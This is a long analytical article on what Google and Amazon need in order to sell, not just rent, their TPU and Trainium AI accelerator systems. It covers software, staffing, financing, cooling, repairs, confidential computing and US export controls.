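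Faster kernels don't always make a service much faster. When Google's engineers made one Ironwood kernel about 20% faster, the whole system's throughput rose only 0.8% with long prompts and 3.8% with long answers, because the kernel accounts for a small part of the work. Larger gains came from changing how the system stores conversations and assigns requests to chips. These changes involve many programs at once and are harder to test automatically than a single kernel. An agent also can't make a model with an attention size of 64 fill a unit 256 numbers wide unless it finds a better arrangement of the data or changes the model.

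Tests can miss errors too. Low-precision arithmetic always gives slightly different results from the reference version, so the tester must decide how large a difference to accept. A kernel can pass at the input sizes tested and fail at others, or introduce a small error that only becomes visible after weeks of training. Amazon's automated testing uses up to 80,000 processor cores and helps both agents and engineers, but few customers could match that scale.

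Some people still doubt Amazon's plan, including, according to TechSpot, the chief executive of Luminal, a startup that builds AI compilers. Reactor's experience gives some support to both sides. Agents helped its small team get a model running on an unfamiliar chip in about two months, but the team also needed help from Amazon's staff and hasn't moved most of its work. Agents also help Nvidia's customers get more out of their GPUs by writing CUDA kernels. They seem to have made it much easier to get a model running on a new chip, but there is less evidence that they can bring it close to the chip's best speed without experts.

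Amazon evidently still wants more experts. On November 23, 2026, it agreed to pay about $7.5 billion to buy the technology behind the Decart Optimization Stack and hire the startup's three founders and its researchers (Dina, 2026, *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*). The software helps models run efficiently on Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Peddie (2026), in *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium*, connects the deal to Amazon's plan to sell Trainium outside its own data centers, where ease of use will matter more. Regulators must still approve the purchase.

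Decart was already an Amazon customer and had used Trainium for live video effects. GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) reports Decart's claim that its software cut the processing time on Trainium from 40 milliseconds to 10 in an early test. A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds, so a system that handles one frame at a time would fall behind at 40 milliseconds, but at 10 it would have 23 left for everything else. The test covers one company's video model, so it doesn't show how much a typical language model would gain.

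At the $10,000 profit per chip assumed earlier, Amazon would have to sell 750,000 Trainium chips to earn back $7.5 billion. Better software also makes the chips Amazon rents out and those that run its own models more useful, so it doesn't have to recover the money from sales alone.

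## The staff and services needed to sell large systems

Better software makes Trainium easier to use, but Amazon also needs people who can sell a system, install it and keep it running. According to Amazon, Peter DeSantis, who leads its work on chips, explained in September 2026 why the cloud had suited specialized hardware so well: "You don't have to build a server and build a supply chain." A cloud customer just starts a machine. When a customer buys a system, the buyer and seller have to divide up the work that the cloud company would otherwise do itself.

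| Step | Who does the work in a sale | What happens in a rental |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and benchmarking | The seller's engineers and the buyer's model team | The customer rents a few chips for a few hours |
| Contract and financing | Salespeople, lawyers, and a bank or leasing company | The customer accepts the cloud company's terms and gets a monthly bill |
| Power, cooling and floors | The seller's site engineers, the buyer's builders and cooling suppliers | The cloud company has already prepared the building |
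| Delivery and acceptance tests | The rack builder, installers and the buyer's engineers | The cloud company tests machines before it rents them out |
| Firmware and security updates | The seller writes them, and the buyer decides when to install them | The cloud company installs them, often unnoticed |
| Monitoring | The buyer's operators, who may share some data with the seller | The cloud company watches the hardware |
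| Spare parts | The seller or a partner, from a warehouse near the buyer | All customers share the cloud company's stock |
| Repair | Field technicians | The customer moves to another machine |
| Public roadmap | The seller's product managers | The customer can rent newer chips when the contract ends |

### Trial, contract and financing

Hyperscalers have an advantage at the trial stage because customers can rent a chip before ordering thousands of them. Haranas reports that Google's large TPU customers start in its cloud. But a rental test runs on Google's network, with Google's staff maintaining the machines, so the same model may run less well in the buyer's own data center.

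A thorough test also takes many people. When SemiAnalysis published its Ironwood results in September 2026, it thanked 15 Google employees by name and the team at Inferact, a startup that develops vLLM. The firm calculated two costs of running the chip, one for Google and one for an outside customer. A buyer needs the second figure because Google's own cost doesn't include the profit Google makes on a sale.

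The contract has to settle who pays if the racks arrive late, how fast the system must run and how quickly a technician must come. A buyer will also want it to promise software updates for as long as the buyer expects to use the machines, because an accelerator is useless without its compiler and firmware.

Many buyers borrow the money or lease the system, and the lender wants to know what the chips will be worth if the buyer stops paying. Lenders have experience with Nvidia's GPUs. In 2023, for example, the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s. TPUs and Trainium chips have no comparable resale record.

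That uncertainty makes a lease more expensive. At 10% interest, a leasing company that buys a chip for $22,500 and expects to resell it after four years for 30% of the price has to charge about $5,640 a year. If it expects to resell the chip for only 10% of the price, it has to charge about $6,610, or 17% more. The seller can reduce the difference by promising to buy the chips back or by guaranteeing the customer's debts, as Google did for Fluidstack's data center lease.

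### Preparing the building

A rack of accelerators needs far more power and cooling than an ordinary server rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.36 tonnes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the water flow needed to remove it is

flow = heat / (specific heat of water · temperature rise)

If water carries away all the heat and warms by 10°C, the rack needs about 2.9 liters of water a second. A hundred such racks need about 290 liters a second, along with pumps, pipes and equipment to cool the water again. A rack that covers about 0.7 square meters also puts nearly two tonnes on each square meter of floor, which is more than many older raised floors can hold.

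The seller's site engineers have to give the buyer's builders the voltage, water temperature, floor load and other requirements long before the racks arrive. A hundred racks, each holding 64 accelerators at $22,500 apiece, cost $144 million. If the chips last five years, each month they sit unused because a mistake left the site without the right transformer or pipe wastes $2.4 million.

Google and Amazon already have engineers who do this work, but they do it in buildings designed to their own company's standards. A bank's data center may have different power equipment, narrower doors or no liquid cooling at all. Engineers have to spend time on each difference, and the next customer's building will have others.

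### Delivery and acceptance tests

Installers connect the power, cooling and network, then turn the system on in stages. They first check each chip and link, then run all the chips at full load for several days, because weak parts often fail early. Running an all-reduce across the whole system then helps reveal slow links. Finally, the buyer runs an agreed model and compares its speed with the figure in the contract. The buyer often withholds part of the payment until the system passes.

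Some faulty chips are hard to catch because they produce wrong answers without reporting an error. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that they found a few such processor cores in every several thousand machines. Google can remove a suspect machine from its own fleet. When the chips are sold, the buyer might first blame its own AI model for the wrong answers, so the seller has to supply tests that find the faulty chip and staff who can interpret the results.

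### Updates and monitoring

Firmware is software stored in the hardware itself, for example to start a chip or control its links. In its own data centers, a cloud company can try a new version on a few machines, extend it gradually to the rest and retire the old one. But a customer who owns the machines may refuse to interrupt a two-month training run for an update, and the seller must then support old versions as well. If Google supported four TPU systems, each with three firmware versions and three compiler versions, it would have 36 combinations to test.

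Security updates are more urgent, but the seller still can't force the buyer to install them. Some government sites have no internet connection, so staff have to carry each update in and check its digital signature before installing it.

To notice a failing part early, the seller needs data such as temperatures, memory errors and lost packets. None of these reveals a customer's prompts or model weights. Other records, such as a copy of the chip's memory taken after a crash, could contain both. The seller therefore has to separate hardware data from customer data and let the buyer inspect what data leaves the site. Even usage figures can be sensitive, since a competitor could use them to tell when a trading firm is training a new model.

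In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that customers install themselves to monitor power use, utilization and errors across a group of GPUs. Trainium's profiler gives Amazon part of what it would need, but the chips' owners would have to agree to share the results.

### Spare parts and repair

Large systems break down often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their high-bandwidth memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. That is about nine failures a year for every 100 GPUs, although not every failure requires a new part.

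At that rate, the owner of 6,400 accelerators would have about 44 failures in four weeks. If replacements take four weeks to arrive and failures are independent, the number of failures would typically vary from this average by about seven (the square root of 44). The owner therefore needs about 60 spares, or 0.9% of its chips, to be 99% sure of having enough. An owner of 64 accelerators needs only two spares, but that is 3% of its chips.

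A cloud company with hundreds of thousands of chips can keep an even smaller share in reserve. It can also move a customer to a working machine immediately and repair the broken one later. To offer owners similar service, a seller has to keep spare parts and employ technicians near them, or pay a partner to do so. Technicians often replace a whole board, which on a four-chip TPU board means removing three good chips along with the bad one.

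### Public roadmaps

Owners need to know years ahead what the next system will require, because they have to design buildings for it. In March 2025 Nvidia named its planned GPU generations through 2028 and announced a rack for 2027 that would draw 600 kilowatts, five times as much as the GB200 rack. A company then planning a data center could leave room for more power and cooling.

Cloud companies can be more secretive because their own staff design the buildings and tenants never see the racks. Amazon has given a production date for Trainium4. Google Cloud lists all four of its eighth-generation systems only as "coming soon", but it does say that the 8i Max puts twice as much silicon in the same rack footprint. Owners with enough power and cooling at a site may therefore be able to upgrade without changing its layout.

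### How Nvidia and AMD fill these jobs

Nvidia leaves much of the work to partners. For years its main product for large customers has been HGX, a board with eight GPUs that companies such as Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro build into their own servers. These companies already had salespeople, warehouses and repair technicians in many countries, so a bank can buy Nvidia's GPUs from the same supplier that services its other computers.

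Nvidia publishes reference designs for whole racks. These are tested plans, covering dimensions, parts, power and cooling, that other companies can copy or adapt. In October 2024 Nvidia gave major parts of its GB200 NVL72 rack design to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. The same month Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, published a plan for a seven-megawatt data center filled with these racks. Nvidia can reuse the same engineering work for hundreds of sites, and partners adapt it to each building.

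A company with partners can still have trouble with large systems. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Nvidia's suppliers had spent months fixing leaks, overheating and faulty connections in its new racks. Nvidia and its partners had sold accelerators for many years and still struggled with a product that joined 72 GPUs. Google and Amazon have run large racks of their own accelerators for years, so they are probably better prepared for the engineering than for the sales and service.

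AMD acquired the system engineers it lacked by buying ZT Systems, a company that designed and built servers for large cloud companies. In August 2024 it agreed to pay $4.9 billion, and it completed the purchase in March 2025. AMD kept about 1,000 engineers who design systems and help customers install them, and sold the factories to the contract manufacturer Sanmina for up to $3 billion. If AMD had kept the factories, it would have competed with the server makers that buy its chips.

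The engineers therefore cost AMD about $1.9 billion, or $1.9 million each. The total is less than 1% of the $220 billion Amazon plans to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. AMD got the new team seven months after announcing the deal, but needed more time to turn their work into a rack that customers could buy.

### Amazon's chip group

DeSantis already managed Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, before it moved out of AWS in December 2025. Bloomberg reported in *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025) that his new organization would combine the unit with Amazon's AI model developers and its quantum computing research. In Amazon's published announcement, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that DeSantis had led the 2006 launch of AWS's computer rental service, driven the 2015 purchase of Annapurna and later taken charge of AWS's infrastructure. DeSantis therefore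 knows both how Amazon designs its chips and what it takes to install them.

Xie and colleagues trace Amazon's outside sales back to this reorganization, which gave the chip group responsibility for its own profit and loss. At the time, Jassy gave a different reason for the change, quoted by Asianet Newsable: "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". That is an argument for co-design. The new structure makes outside sales easier, but Jassy's explanation doesn't show that he created it for that purpose. He first publicly raised the possibility of selling racks four months later.

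DeSantis has since brought back Mike Clayville to develop a sales strategy for the chips, according to TechSpot. Clayville helped build AWS's business with large companies and left in 2020 for the payments company Stripe. He knows how big customers buy technology, but at AWS he mostly sold services that ran in Amazon's own data centers. A hardware business also needs site engineers, repair technicians and spare parts.

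Amazon already has some of the staff and services needed to sell large systems, since its technicians install and maintain Outposts racks and AI Factories in customers' buildings. Amazon keeps control of that equipment, so it can enter the site, replace parts and update software on its own schedule. If it sells a Trainium system, it may need the owner's permission to do any of these things.

Buyers also want to know whether Amazon will still be making Trainium in ten years. Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, has said that chips could become as central to Amazon as AWS, its marketplace and its Prime membership program. According to TechSpot, DeSantis told Bloomberg that his group had long been enthusiastic about the business but had talked about it less openly. These remarks may reassure buyers a little, but a contract guaranteeing parts and software updates would reassure them more.

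### Google's TPU systems

Thomas Kurian, who heads Google Cloud, describes the TPU system Google sells as hardware, system software, compilers and the optical network, "the whole thing assembled as a system". The buyer can therefore call one company when a model runs slowly, whether the fault is in a cable or the compiler, but Google's support staff have to understand all of these parts.

Partners can take over some of the work. Oracle, which will offer TPUs in its own cloud from 2027, has data centers, technicians and a sales force used to dealing with banks and governments. Crux AI, an infrastructure provider, will also offer TPU systems, giving Google another route to customers. If partners handle customers' first calls and most repairs, Google's engineers can concentrate on faults that only they can fix.

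When Anat Ashkenazi announced that Google had made its first deliveries, she did not indicate how the company divides this work. Ghoshal notes that the systems could have gone to large companies, governments or other cloud providers. A cloud provider would need much less help than a company installing its first liquid-cooled rack.

### Is the TPU 8tx meant for customers' own buildings?

The TPU 8tx uses the same accelerator chip as the 8t, but its host processors are AMD's Epyc instead of Google's own Axion. Epyc is an x86 processor, so it uses the same basic instructions as Intel's server chips. EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026) reports that requests from highly regulated customers were one reason for the design.

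Encryption normally protects data in storage or traveling over a network, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. Anyone who controls the machine could then try to read it from memory. In the 8tx, prompts, weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU, and the hardware isolates them while the TPU runs.

Before releasing any data, the system checks that each accelerator is genuine and properly configured. This check is called attestation, and it usually works as follows:

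1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware records which firmware it has loaded and signs that record with the key.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved firmware.
4. If both are correct, the customer's software sends the key that decrypts the model or the data.

Google does not present the 8tx mainly as a product for customers' own buildings. Its product page describes the system as suitable for regulated companies and governments that run AI models "alongside their most sensitive data", but doesn't specify where the machines are located. In the announcement, Vahdat lists installation in customers' data centers as the newest use of TPUs in general.

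However, Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, told journalists that select customers would be able to put the 8tx in their own data centers, according to a report cited in TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Lohmeyer also argued that the technology makes it harder for a machine's operators to reach sensitive data, even in another company's building. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) gives its own judgment that both the 8tx and the 8i Max suit private data centers better than the cloud, though "select customers" suggests a more limited offer.

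The protection is most useful when the owner of the data or the model does not run the machine. For example, a bank that rents TPUs doesn't want Google's technicians to see its records, and an AI developer whose model runs in the bank's building doesn't want the bank's technicians to copy the weights. A bank that runs its own model on its own machines needs the protection less. The 8tx could therefore help Google sell to customers who want to run someone else's model, such as Google's Gemini, on their own site.

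Google hasn't explained why it chose AMD's processor. TechRadar points out that Google's existing confidential computing services run on AMD and Intel processors, not on Axion, and that Google's security experts have already examined the firmware of AMD's security processor. An x86 host processor may also make the system easier to fit into a customer's data center, where most software was probably written for x86.

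AMD warns that the cloud provider or server manufacturer must turn on the security features, EconoTimes reports. For a system in a customer's building, Google or its rack builder presumably has to do this before delivery. Google hasn't published important details of the security design, and a careful government buyer would want its own experts to examine them before ordering.

### What changes when hardware leaves the seller's buildings

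A buyer can open a rack, photograph the boards and send a chip to a laboratory for analysis. Contracts can forbid this, but the seller may never learn of a breach. The added risk is probably modest for Google and Amazon, because much about their hardware can be learned without buying it. Google has published detailed papers about its TPUs and optical switches, and SemiAnalysis learned much about how Amazon's Trainium3 works by running small test programs on it. A competitor would also need years to turn what it learned into a chip, and by then the original would be out of date. Firmware keys are a greater concern, because an attacker who has the hardware has unlimited time to try to extract them.

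Exporting AI chips brings legal duties. The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover advanced accelerators in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. The entry uses a score called total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using the bit length that gives the highest result. A score of 4,800 is enough to bring a data center chip under the strictest part of the entry. The TPU 8t, with 12,600 trillion four-bit operations per second, scores 50,400.

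An exporter needs a license to send such a chip to China. In January 2025 the department extended the requirement to nearly every country, but in May it announced it would not enforce the extension. Under the earlier rules, the requirement covers China and several dozen other countries, as well as companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

A January 2026 rule lets the department consider some sales to China case by case if the chip has a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPU 8t exceeds both limits, though it is only just over the memory limit at 6,528. Trainium3 is below both, with a score of about 20,160 and a memory speed of 4,900. The exporter also has to show, among other things, that the sale won't leave American customers short of chips, which would be difficult while Trainium is nearly sold out. The rules have changed often,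 so a seller has to check them before each delivery.

Cloud companies already have staff who deal with these rules. Under Section 734.13 of the regulations, any shipment out of the United States is an export, so AWS may need a license even to equip its own data center abroad. AWS still controls the chips in that data center, but when it sells a system, it has to find out who the buyer is, who will really use the machines and whether the buyer might pass them on. It must also keep the records for five years.

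Such checks can fail. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of sending, or trying to send, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs to China and other prohibited destinations. A cloud company avoids this risk by keeping rented chips in its own buildings, although a customer can still hide who is using them over the internet.

A cloud company can also end a rental. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after press reports that the unit had stored recordings from mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. If the ministry had owned the machines, Microsoft could have withheld updates and spare parts, but the machines would have kept working for months or years.

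A seller could build a remote off switch into its chips, but many buyers would refuse it, and a hacker who took control of it could shut down every system at once. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs had no such switch and should not have one. For some foreign governments, the main reason to buy instead of rent is that the seller cannot cut them off.

### Is the missing staff a cause or a result?

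A company that only rents out its chips has no reason to employ people to sell them or repair them at customers' sites. The resulting lack of staff can then reinforce the decision to rent. Without a sales team, the company hears less from customers who want to buy, and any manager who proposes a sale has to ask for a new organization as well as chips.

The comparison with AMD suggests that a company with enough money can get much of the staff and services it lacks fairly quickly. Google and Amazon also had some relevant experience. Google began selling search servers to companies in 2002, and since 2021 it has offered a version of its cloud that runs in customers' own buildings, partly on hardware from Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. If Google had wanted to sell TPUs in 2020, it could probably have built a team to do so within a year or two.

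Google's entry in 2026 supports this view. It made its first deliveries within about three months of Pichai saying it would consider selling TPUs. By October, Meta was running models on TPUs in production, and Tom's Hardware reported that the machines were in Meta's own data centers. Preparation took longer than three months, since Anthropic had ordered its racks in 2025, but even counting from that order, Google and its partners needed less than a year.

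But Google began with customers who needed little help. Broadcom sold Anthropic the racks, Fluidstack agreed to run them, and Anthropic's own engineers could program the chips. Meta runs some of the largest data centers in the world. These sales show that Google could start without a large support organization of its own, but not that it could serve hundreds of ordinary companies the same way.

Small buyers are also much less profitable to support. At the $2,500 per chip assumed earlier, Anthropic's 400,000 chips would fund $1 billion of support. A single rack of 64 chips would fund $160,000, which might not cover one experienced engineer for a year. Google can afford a team for each of its largest buyers, but it will probably have to reach most others through companies such as Oracle that already have technicians nearby.
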